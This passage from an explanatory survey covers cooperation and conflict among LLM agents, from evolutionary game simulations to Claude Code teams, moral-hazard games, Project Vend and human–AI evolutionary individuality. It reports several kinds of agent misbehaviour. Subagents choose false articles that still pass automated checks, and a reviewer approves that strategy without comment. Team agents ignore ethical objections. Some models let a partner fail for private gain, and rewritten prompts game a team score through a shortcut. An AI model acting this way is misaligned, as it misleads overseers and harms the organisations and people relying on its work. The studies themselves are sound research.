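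where *d* is the other agent's fitness minus its own. It switches half of the time if the two earn the same, and 73 per cent of the time if the other earns 1 unit more. Now and then, a single agent with a different model enters, and its model either takes over or disappears before the next newcomer arrives. In the long run, each model holds the population for a certain share of the time.

| Risk | Leading model and its share of the time, 6 agents | Groups that reach the target | Leading model and its share of the time, 30 agents | Groups that reach the target | Groups that reach the target with a random model |
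|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen, 89% | 9% | Qwen, 100% | 0% | 76% |
| 50% | Qwen, 66% | 28% | Gemini, 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 90% | Qwen, 47% | 47% | Gemini, 100% | 100% | 76% |

When the population has only six agents, they all play in one group, and selection favours Qwen, which contributes least relative to the others. At a risk of 90 per cent, the calculated success rate is 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent if the model is picked at random. The 47 per cent was not observed in groups playing under selection, but is an average of each model's success rate when it plays only with itself, weighted by the model's share of the time. Qwen has 47 per cent of the weight and never reaches the target, GPT has 29 per cent and reaches it in 80 per cent of its games, and Gemini has 23 per cent and always reaches it.

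With 30 agents, tables form at random, and Gemini wins at moderate and high risk. To see why, suppose that one Qwen agent enters a population of Gemini agents at a risk of 90 per cent. In a population of six, every Gemini agent has to share a table with it, so they all earn 9.2 units and Qwen is slightly ahead with 9.5. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent has only a 5 in 29 chance of sitting with the Qwen agent, so its average payoff is

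(5/29) × 9.2 + (24/29) × 20 = 18.1

The Qwen agent always sits with five Gemini agents and still earns 9.5 units, so others have little reason to imitate it. Even one more agent than fits at a table makes a difference. In a population of seven, the Gemini agents would average 11.0 units. At this risk, the long-run winner also changes from Qwen to Gemini at a population of seven.

In Price equation terms, a population of one table has no selection between groups, and selection within the group always favours whoever contributes less. When there are many tables, those that miss the target earn less than the rest, and this can outweigh the low contributor's advantage over its tablemates. At a risk of 10 per cent, missing the target reduces earnings so little that Qwen wins in both populations.

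The winner also depends on which models take part. Without Qwen, GPT wins in the population of six, and without Gemini, GPT wins in the population of 30 at moderate and high risk. If imitation is much less sensitive to payoffs, GPT narrowly leads in the population of six at those risk levels. The wording of the prompt may matter even more. When the researchers removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units, and its groups began to reach the target. All the selection results come from the original wording, so they may reflect Qwen's response to one prompt more than a lasting trait.

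### Selfish and collective strategies among 512 users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept population size fixed and varied group size. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then write it as code. Half the prompts asked for a Selfish strategy and half for a Collective one that put the group first. The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. Because a finished strategy runs without the model, they could simulate 512 people who each use an AI assistant with little computation.

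In each generation, the simulated users play at least four games in randomly formed groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compares rewards with one other and may copy that user's model and attitude (Selfish or Collective). A user who switches receives a new strategy, drawn at random from those the chosen model wrote for that attitude, rather than the other user's code. Users therefore inherit only the model and the attitude. Variation comes from the six combinations of the two and from occasional random changes, and fitness is the total reward. Selection is mild, because even a user with the lowest possible reward copies one with the highest only 73 per cent of the time.

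Each game lasts 20 rounds. In the public goods game, a cooperator gives up one unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among all members of the group. In the collective-risk game, every member gains two units if at least half of the group gives up one. In the third game, members harvest a shared resource that grows back, but they can destroy it in a single round if everyone takes the larger harvest. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations. They measured welfare on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest total reward possible in the game, to 100 per cent, the highest.

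| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in large groups in all three games. Small groups kept many more Collective users in the public goods and shared-resource games, but not in the collective-risk game. Much of the success with the shared resource came from one model, Gemini. About 84 per cent of users there ended up with it, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, and its strategies managed the resource well in groups of four under either instruction.

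### Why smaller groups help

In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and split equally among the group, so a cooperator gets back half of each unit it gives in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of the users are Collective and groups form at random, the chance that a group of four consists entirely of Collective users is one in 16. For a group of 64, it is about one in 18 billion billion.

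Willis and colleagues suggest that groups consisting only of Collective users do well enough to offset the losses of Collective users in mixed groups. This could not happen in the public goods game if Collective users always cooperated, because each would lose half a unit per round whatever the others did. It can happen if they stop cooperating when others stop. On average, Gemini's Collective strategies for this game came closest to the simple rule of cooperating in the first round and then continuing only if all three others cooperated in the previous round. The next table shows what users of this rule would earn over 20 rounds, alone and alongside users who never cooperate.

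| Group of four | Each user of the rule | Each user who never cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Four users of the rule | 40 | – |
| Three users of the rule, one who never cooperates | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| Four who never cooperate | – | 20 |

A user who never cooperates does slightly better than the other members of its group, but much worse than the members of a fully cooperative group. If groups form at random, users of the rule earn more on average once they make up about 30 per cent of the population. In groups of 64, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent, because one defector is enough to end cooperation in the whole group. A more forgiving rule would sustain cooperation despite a few defectors, but would also let them benefit from others' cooperation without contributing.

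In the collective-risk game, a group needs only half of its members to contribute, and Collective strategies often contribute more than that. A defector can then keep its unit without risking the group's benefit, which may explain why Collective users became rare even in groups of four.

Large populations helped cooperation in the work of Huynh and colleagues, while large groups harmed it here. These findings are compatible because in both cases cooperation does best when the population consists of many small groups. A defector then harms a few agents, including itself, and agents in other groups do visibly better.

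The researchers asked for selfishness in the prompts, so it did not evolve in this experiment. Imitation determined only how common each instruction became. The simulated users also switched models based only on reward, whereas real customers may stay with a model out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

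### Games between two players

Cooperation has held up better in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents running on GPT-4o inherited strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, though its stability depended heavily on which agents could play each other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) put strategies written by newer models under selection in a population of 12 and also found a persistent bias towards cooperation.

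These results seem to conflict with those of Willis and colleagues, but the games differ in who is harmed when a player stops cooperating. A player with a single partner can stop cooperating with that partner and harm nobody else, whereas a cooperator that stops giving in a public goods game punishes the whole group. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared the two games using agents that could send each other messages. Selection drove deceptive agents out of the population in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but free-riders gained in the public goods game. Here too, the researchers had prompted some agents to be honest and others to be deceptive.

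### Selection and competition between teams

Muir selected hens for breeding by the cage, so whole groups succeeded or failed together. Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues applied group selection to language models in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (June 2026). According to Huynh and colleagues, the evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but remained prosocial under group selection.

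Instructions can also make groups compete without any selection. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with six agents running on the same small model. In one tournament, every agent played every other for the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three played only against each other for the highest team score. In a third, agents played both teammates and rivals, aiming for both a high personal score and a high team score. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

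| Model | Personal score | Team score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament. Some of the increase comes from the pairings, because agents cooperated more with teammates and only this tournament allowed teammates to play each other, which they did in 6 of its 15 matches.

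The first round of each match allows a fairer comparison, because agents did not yet know their opponent's identity or team. Qwen3 cooperated in 39 per cent of first rounds in the combined tournament, compared with 27 and 26 per cent in the other two. Phi-4 cooperated in 43 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in both of the others. But two in five matches were against a teammate, so an agent still had more reason to cooperate than in a tournament without teammates. Cogito, which cooperated most when only the team score counted, also did worst on questions about how the game worked.

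Tonini and Galke did not copy or remove agents between matches, and the prompts set each agent's aim. Cooperation therefore rose because of the instructions and the choice of opponents, not through inheritance between agents.

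## AI subagents working for one organization

In most of those experiments, agents played games and the more successful ones spread. In companies, by contrast, a lead agent usually divides up a job, starts several subagents and combines what they return. The subagents stop when the job ends and leave no copies, but their goals can still conflict with each other's or with the organization's. They can also harm the organization without any such conflict.

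### How a lead agent divides the work

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents one such system as it stood in October 2026. Claude Code is the company's tool for programming with AI agents, and its team feature is experimental. A job goes through these steps:

1. The user describes the job to the lead, which breaks it into tasks on a shared list and marks which ones have to wait for others.
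2. The lead starts teammates. Each is a separate session with its own context, the text that a model can take into account at once.
3. Teammates take tasks from the list, or the lead assigns them. They can message each other directly.
4. The lead combines the results.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a simpler arrangement, in which a subagent does a side task in its own context and returns only a summary to the agent that started it.

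| | Among agents working on one job |
|---|---|
| Weights | The same by default, though the user can choose another model for any agent |
| Instructions | Different for each role and task |
| Context | Separate |
| Tools and permissions | Mostly inherited from the main session, but the user can restrict them for each subagent |
| Memory | Optional notes that a subagent keeps between sessions |
| Measure of success | Whatever tests the user or the lead sets for each task |

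Two agents with identical weights can come into conflict, unlike clonal cells with identical genes, because the agents can have opposing instructions. For example, one may have to finish a feature by Friday while the other has to block unsafe code.

The lead also has less control than it may seem to. A teammate can begin a risky task by writing a plan, but the software approves every such plan automatically, without the lead checking it. The usual permission checks still apply to whatever the teammate then edits or runs, and users can add a script that keeps a task from counting as complete until it passes a test. Most subagents load the file that holds a project's standing instructions, but two built-in ones, for searching and planning, skip it to save time and money, so they may miss information. Those two cannot edit files, which limits the harm.

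### A subtask that passes its checks

Suppose a company wants software that recommends 50 news articles a day. The company wants many readers, but it considers each false article as bad as losing 2,000 views. The lead agent gives one subagent the narrower task of choosing articles that attract as many views as possible. An automatic check requires 50 articles with at least 50,000 expected views in total. Genuine articles attract 1,000 views each, and the 40 false ones available attract 1,500 each.

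| Articles chosen | Expected views | Passes the check | Value to the company, in views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 genuine | 50,000 | Yes | 50,000 |
| 40 genuine, 10 false | 55,000 | Yes | 35,000 |
| 10 genuine, 40 false | 70,000 | Yes | −10,000 |

The last choice gives the subagent its highest score and does the company the most harm. A reviewer that only reruns the check will approve it, and the lead will receive a summary reporting 70,000 expected views. The subagent's score doesn't include the harm from false articles, just as a bullying hen's egg count doesn't include the eggs her bullying keeps her cage-mates from laying.

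The example simplifies a task from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Single agents and teams, all running on Claude Opus 4.1, did the task separately. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among coding agents, which had to approve each other's code. The teams' software attracted more views than the single agents' software but recommended a larger share of false articles. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

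Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. In one run, an agent devised an evaluation strategy that maximized false articles and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced ranking but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

Shen and colleagues also tested software for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and ten consulting tasks based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. In the consulting teams, agents with different roles emailed each other and produced a joint proposal. The researchers scored proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Teams scored higher than single agents on business value but lower on following the principles. Human raters also found that teams followed the principles less well,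 giving their proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' own scores.

The gap depended on the model. The next table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
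|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on two kinds of task but did not change on the third. GPT-4.1 showed no gap because its single agents scored as poorly as its teams. Teams are therefore not always worse than their members, but testing a model alone does not show how a team of its copies will behave.

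### Opposed aims, poor coordination or a shared weakness

A harmful result may come from opposed aims, poor coordination or a weakness that all the agents share. If aims are opposed, an agent will keep doing harm even after it learns what the project needs, because its instructions or score favour the harmful action. If the cause is poor coordination, giving the agents the missing information should be enough. Neither more information nor a change to the instructions or score would fix a shared weakness, but a reviewer running on a different model might catch the mistake.

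The false articles seem to have resulted mostly from poor coordination. Single agents saw the whole problem and usually added safeguards, but the teams no longer saw all of it once the manager had divided it up. Similarly, in consulting, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did not.

The consulting case then became closer to a goal conflict, because some agents were trying to change or stop a proposal that others were trying to finish. Agents working on their subtasks ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents that had raised them. The approval of the false-article strategy is harder to classify, because it could reflect either careless review or a tendency to defer that every copy of the model has.

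### Conflict between a team and its company

Biologists can describe conflict between part and whole by counting offspring, but this does not work for agents that have none. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) proposes describing it in terms of aims instead. Under a test taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and aims to it helps to predict what it does. This is usually true of a corporation but not of a crowd in a shopping mall. A system has hierarchical agency if it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, as with a corporation and its departments. Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents, so a subagent can be a person or a department as well as an AI agent.

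*Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, a 2022 post from the group Kulveit co-founded, uses the term "vertical conflict" for cases such as a team and its company competing for the loyalty of the team's members. A similar conflict could arise among AI agents if a group of subagents had its own target, such as closing as many bug reports as possible, while the company wanted the bugs fixed.

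Game theory mostly deals with conflicts between agents at the same level, such as two rival companies. Kulveit wants an equivalent theory for conflicts between levels. It should represent wholes and parts as the same kind of object, give each beliefs and aims, and describe how a whole can gain agency while its parts lose it. Kulveit knew of no theory that did all this. The Price equation covers two levels, but it counts descendants and doesn't represent aims.

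In the comments, a reader asked if what matters is simply whether the agents at the top have the right aims. Kulveit replied that the whole is not necessarily more powerful than its parts, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society. Kulveit also expected the first artificial general intelligence to be a composite in roughly the way a human mind is.

The reader objected to the comparison, arguing that describing a mind as several agents is of little use and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. On this view, AI systems would likewise have components with different abilities and tendencies, but few would be much like agents.

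Kulveit's test allows for this possibility, since its only criterion is whether the description helps with prediction. The objection is most convincing for components inside a single model. A Claude Code teammate has its own instructions, tools and messages, and knowing its assignment helps predict what it will do. A subagent that searches some files and returns a summary is closer to a function in an ordinary program, and calling it an agent adds little.

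### When helping a partner is costly

A clearer test of opposed aims would give an agent a private reason to withhold something its partner needs. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party has to make an effort that is hard to observe and mainly benefits someone else.

Malenfant (2026) turned the problem into a text game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each choose among options with visible values. One option in each set is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks incurs a query cost and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. It can then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing its best safe option, and each earns another 0.50 if both do so. In the standard version, the agents do not know that the unsafe option always has the highest visible value, so an agent that picks the most valuable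 option without a warning will be wrong.

With a query cost of 0.20, the payoffs are as follows.

| | First agent | Second agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both query | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| First answers its own question, second queries | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both answer their own questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each agent earns more by answering its own question, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both do so than if neither does. This holds for any query cost between 0.15 and 0.30.

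To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always used the information correctly. The reward for team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. With a query cost of *k*, querying pays the agent only if

α > 0.35 + *k*

For example, when the cost is 0.10 and the share is 40 per cent, an agent that queries gives up 0.45 to gain 0.40, a net loss of 0.05. The pair gains 1 for the same 0.45. The next table shows how often three models queried when querying would lower their own payoff by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05.

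| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

Fable 5, by contrast, queried in 98 per cent of the decisions where this reduced its own payoff, although it could always identify the option with the higher payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Opus queried in 46 per cent of such decisions, mostly when its share was further below the threshold.

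Sol and Nemotron let a partner fail when helping would have slightly reduced their own payoff. Malenfant created this goal conflict by assigning the private payoff. The result shows that some models will act on a conflicting payoff when given one, but it doesn't show that their aims conflict without it.

In the full game, with a model in both roles, the reasons for failure were more mixed. These results are for a query cost of 0.10.

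| Model | Queried | Passed the information on | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 9% | 0% |

At this cost, an agent also does better by querying if its partner queries, so private incentives alone do not explain the failures. Gemma usually bought the information but rarely passed it on correctly. About half of Fable's responses did not follow the required format. Fable almost always helped the scripted partner, however, so its behavior depends heavily on the setting.

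Sol's query rate fell from 99 per cent at a cost of 0.15 to 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4 per cent at 0.40. It mostly kept querying at costs where each agent could have gained by stopping, and largely stopped near the point where querying no longer benefited the pair.

### Teams that share an aim

Agents can get in each other's way even if they have the same aim and the same weights. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave coding jobs with 20 subtasks to teams of one to five identical agents. They compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law, a limit from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *s* workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job can go at most

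1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as with one worker. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 when 90 per cent of the job can be split, 1.7 when half can, and 1.2 when a fifth can. Teams gained most on the jobs that were easiest to split and almost nothing on the most sequential ones. Even on the easiest jobs, teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, although the researchers had assigned every subtask in advance. When agents chose their own subtasks, they also made conflicting changes, spent effort on messages and had to wait for slow members. A clash over a file does not imply a clash of aims.

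Sharing a budget brings the agents' interests closer to conflict. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six economic games. They then ran each model as four small teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report, for a total of 17,388 runs. The teams worked in sequence and drew their tokens from one budget, so a wasteful team could leave too little for the next.

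In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, which leaves less for another group whose success they also need. Models that drew more from the pool wrote worse reports. For each standard deviation of extra withdrawal, the reports scored 0.23 lower on completeness, 0.16 lower on quality and 0.02 lower on accuracy, on scales from 0 to 1.

In the other games, cooperation had a mixed relationship with team performance. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Those that took more from a shared resource wrote less accurate reports that scored higher on quality. The researchers adjusted for size and ability, but they still had to separate the effects of eleven measures using only 41 models, and they present the results as associations. A model that takes too much in a game may simply be bad at planning, which would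 also hurt its reports.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

Companies often deal with poor decisions by adding a manager. *Project Vend* (2025) tried this in a real shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. In the first phase, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a newer Claude model, better tools and a manager called Seymour Cash, an agent running on the same model. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

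Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of items given away fell by half. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed now, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

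Claudius, the shopkeeper, and Cash, its manager, communicated constantly and do not seem to have had opposed aims. Their problems most likely came from a shared weakness. Anthropic notes that Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, and suspects that training to be helpful made them too generous. The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic changed several things at once and thinks the improvement may have come in spite of Cash. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more, as did adding an agent with the clearly separate job of designing and ordering merchandise.

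Leaders have done better in other settings. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, simulated groups of agents harvesting a shared, renewable resource. Candidates proposed a policy, the other agents voted, and the winner's policy guided the next harvest. Elected leadership increased the group's total welfare by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent. These leaders offered a common plan, and only they saw how much each agent had really taken. Cash, by contrast, mainly judged requests that a copy of the same model had already found reasonable.

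Incidents outside experiments are harder to diagnose. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents had acted against its interests. Harm to the company does not by itself show that an agent had aims opposed to the company's, because an agent that misreads an instruction or lacks information can do the same damage.

### Individual and team reward

Training can create or remove conflicts of interest, depending on whose success it rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Malenfant's game with a query cost of 0.20, suppose both agents start by querying. If training rewards each agent's own payoff, an agent that switches to answering its own question raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.50, so training reinforces the switch. Once both have switched, each gets only 0.35.

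If training rewards the average payoff, it discourages the same switch, which lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.15. This removes the conflict of interest but leaves a coordination problem. If both agents begin by answering their own questions, one that starts to query lowers the average from 0.35 to 0.15. With these numbers, training on the average pushes agents towards querying only if they already query more than 40 per cent of the time.

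Examples of good teamwork can provide that start. Malenfant trained models to imitate scripted games in which agents queried, warned each other and used the warnings. The success rate of SmolLM3-3B teams rose from 1 to 65 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B went from almost never querying to querying 75 per cent of the time, but its teams still succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of games.

A team's score can also rise without teamwork. In another test, Malenfant left the weights unchanged and had a model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions, guided by the pair's average score. Muse's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its query rate fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. Under its new instructions, Muse assumed that the option with the highest visible value was unsafe, which was always true in the games used for scoring. Malenfant then changed which options were unsafe and kept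 the instructions fixed.

| Unsafe option | Muse with original instructions | Muse with rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest in value | 22% | 100% |
| Unrelated to value | 89% | 12.5% |
| Always the lowest in value | 100% | 0% |

Opus produced three sets of instructions that all reached 100 per cent in the original game, so the team score there showed no difference between them. Two relied on the same shortcut and failed in the same way when the pattern changed. The third told the agents to query, and it still succeeded every time.

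To fix this, Malenfant rewarded the difference a query makes. The method creates games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no shortcut works in all of them. It then replays each game with and without the query, and gives credit only if querying improves the result in every version, after a deduction for the query. With instructions developed this way, Muse and Opus queried, passed on warnings and acted on them, whichever options were unsafe. Smaller open-weight models also learned to query, but often failed to act on the warnings.

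## Companies and human–AI partnerships as possible new individuals

Training on a team's score makes the team's members succeed or fail together, but only because a developer chose that score. Companies also succeed or fail as wholes when they compete, so some researchers apply theories of multilevel selection to them. Many companies now combine people with AI agents, and other researchers ask whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, as a host cell and the ancestor of mitochondria once did.

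### A Price equation for people and AI agents

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats companies, or departments within them, as groups of people and AI agents. The trait that changes is performance (*π*), such as productivity or accuracy. Fitness (*w*) is success in gaining influence. For a group, this could mean getting a larger budget or having others copy its practices. For a person, it could mean promotion, and for an AI agent, more frequent use or more computing power. Performance and fitness can diverge, for example if head office gives a larger budget to a weaker department.

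Harré keeps the between-group term of the ordinary Price equation but replaces the within-group term with four terms, each averaged over all groups. These terms use *h* for humans and *a* for AI agents.

| Term | Positive when |
|---|---|
| Cov(*W*, *Π*), between groups | Groups with better average performance grow more |
| Cov(*w*ₕ, *π*ₕ), among people | People who perform better gain more influence |
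| Cov(*w*ₐ, *π*ₐ), among AI agents | Agents that perform better get more use |
| Cov(*w*ₕ, *π*ₐ), across the two | People who gain influence work with better agents |
| Cov(*w*ₐ, *π*ₕ), across the two | Agents that get more use work with better people |

The five terms in Harré's equation add up to mean fitness times the change in average performance. The last two depend on who works with whom, because each pair of a person and an agent is weighted by how much they work together. These two terms can be negative, for example when a company assigns its best agents to its weakest staff.

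### Two people and two agents

The ordinary Price equation holds for any set of numbers. A single company with four posts is enough to test whether Harré's version does too. There is no selection between groups, because there is only one company. A member's fitness here is the number of posts next year whose holders work exactly as that member does.

| Member | Performance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
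| Person 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 1 |

A second copy of Agent 1 replaces Person 2, and average performance rises from 7 to 8.5. Mean fitness is 1, so the five terms should add up to 1.5. The covariance is 0.5 among the people and 0.5 among the agents. The next table adds the cross terms.

| Who works together | Sum of the two cross terms | Sum of all terms | Actual value |
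|---|---|---|---|
| Both people equally with both agents | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Person 1 with Agent 1, Person 2 with Agent 2 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Person 1 with Agent 2, Person 2 with Agent 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The extended equation is therefore not an identity. Its right side changes with the working arrangements even when nobody's performance or fitness does. A split that always balances, where *q* is the share of members who are people and a bar marks an average, is

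Cov(*w*, *π*) = *q* Cov(*w*ₕ, *π*ₕ) + (1 − *q*) Cov(*w*ₐ, *π*ₐ) + *q*(1 − *q*)(*w̄*ₕ − *w̄*ₐ)(*π̄*ₕ − *π̄*ₐ)

In the example, this gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.0 = 1.5. The last term is the effect of one type of member replacing the other. It accounts for two-thirds of the change here, and Harré's equation leaves it out.

The cross terms may still be worth measuring, because a good AI agent could help a person win promotion. But that is a claim about what causes fitness, so the extended equation is a model that data could contradict. Harré lists measuring these terms in real companies as an open problem. If *w* is a promotion rate, even the ordinary equation no longer gives the change in average performance, because a promotion does not create a second employee who works the same way.

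### Penalties that grow with each offence

Harré also models how a company's rules affect its members' behaviour. The main example is graduated sanctions, one of eight principles that Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources successfully. Maine lobster fishers, for instance, first warn an intruder, then interfere with the intruder's traps, then destroy gear, and finally exclude the person from the area.

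Harré adds such penalties to a prisoner's dilemma scored in years of jail. Two cooperators get 1 year each and two defectors get 2. If only one player defects, that player gets none and the other gets 3. Defecting therefore saves a year whatever the other player does. Under the new rule, a defector with *k* earlier defections serves an extra *λk* years, where *λ* sets the severity. Defection stops paying when

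*λk* > 1

If *λ* is 0.4, the first defection saves 1 year, the second saves 0.6, the third saves 0.2, and the fourth adds 0.2. A first mistake goes unpunished. Harré suggests letting the count of past defections fade with time.

Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid even the early offences. But the penalty applies only to further defections, so a planner facing a partner that never retaliates would do best to defect three times and then stop, saving 1.8 years. The rule also requires tracking each offender's defections from one job to the next. If a subagent exists for only one job, the count will restart at zero on the next job unless the company keeps a record for something that lasts longer, such as the model or its instructions.

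Sanctions cost money to run, and in Harré's model they compete with cheaper rules, such as tit-for-tat, in which each agent copies its partner's last move. Let *r* be the share of companies with a given rule and *V* the rule's benefit to a company minus its cost. The share then grows at the rate

*r*(*V* − average *V*)

Good rules can spread if companies copy successful rivals. But a company that copies a rival's rule is not the rival's offspring, so the rules evolve rather than the companies, which need not reproduce.

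### Companies without offspring

Rainey, whose group ran the *Pseudomonas* experiments, points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. One company can drive out another just by growing. Rainey's earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), compares the same process among human societies to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

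Franchises and spin-offs are more like offspring, but much of what makes a business work is in its employees' heads. Harré likens a company's routines to genes but notes that organizations also pass them to one another.

AI could make companies better at producing offspring. Rainey imagines a business whose routines, accumulated knowledge and ways of making decisions are stored in a portable AI system. Its owners could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit people and build a similar organization. Competition would then favour businesses that reliably produce descendants like themselves. Rainey expects these businesses to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

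A standard formula from animal breeding shows why accurate copying matters. The improvement from one generation to the next equals the parents' advantage over the average multiplied by the share of that advantage their offspring inherit. Suppose the companies that start new ones score 10 points above average. The next generation improves by 1 point if the new companies inherit a tenth of that advantage, and by 9 points if they inherit nine-tenths.

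If AI systems are easy to copy, that could also prevent companies from evolving as units. If one supplier sold the same system to every company, companies would become more alike, leaving less variation for selection to act on. If companies could adopt each other's systems, a successful system could spread even if the company that first used it had no offshoots, much as some bacteria can jump between hosts. For a company and its AI to evolve together, the system would have to pass mainly from the company to its own offshoots. Neither Rainey nor Harré measures how closely new companies resemble the ones they came from, so how much these effects matter is unknown.

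### Passing AI from parent to child

The 2023 article considers a smaller unit, one person with one AI device. Rainey thinks whole human societies are very unlikely to become individuals. Even if a government forced people into closed breeding groups and split the successful ones, the new groups might not resemble the old ones, and members would often gain by breaking the rules.

Pairs made up of a person and an AI device would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection if every family copied what the parents' AI had learned onto each child's device. The pairs would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Some parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. The copying rule would be a scaffold, like the separate patches that make groups of microbes compete.

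Rainey's group has shown with bacteria that such a rule can work. The researchers filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red and green *Pseudomonas* cells, which differed only in their fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used each to start two new communities of about 100 cells. Both colours persisted for 35 rounds. When they chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green cells took over every one. The experiment shows that outside selection can keep two partners together, but not that they come to depend on each other. Rainey predicts that they eventually would, as happens in a computer model.

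A human generation is much longer than 48 hours, and what a child's AI inherits would have to last until that child has children. If software updates and other outside influences replace 20 per cent of the inherited material each year, only 0.4 per cent is left after 25 years, compared with 60 per cent if they replace 2 per cent a year. The people who control the updates could therefore have more influence than the parents over what the next generation inherits. Rainey also warns that political or religious groups could alter what parents pass on.

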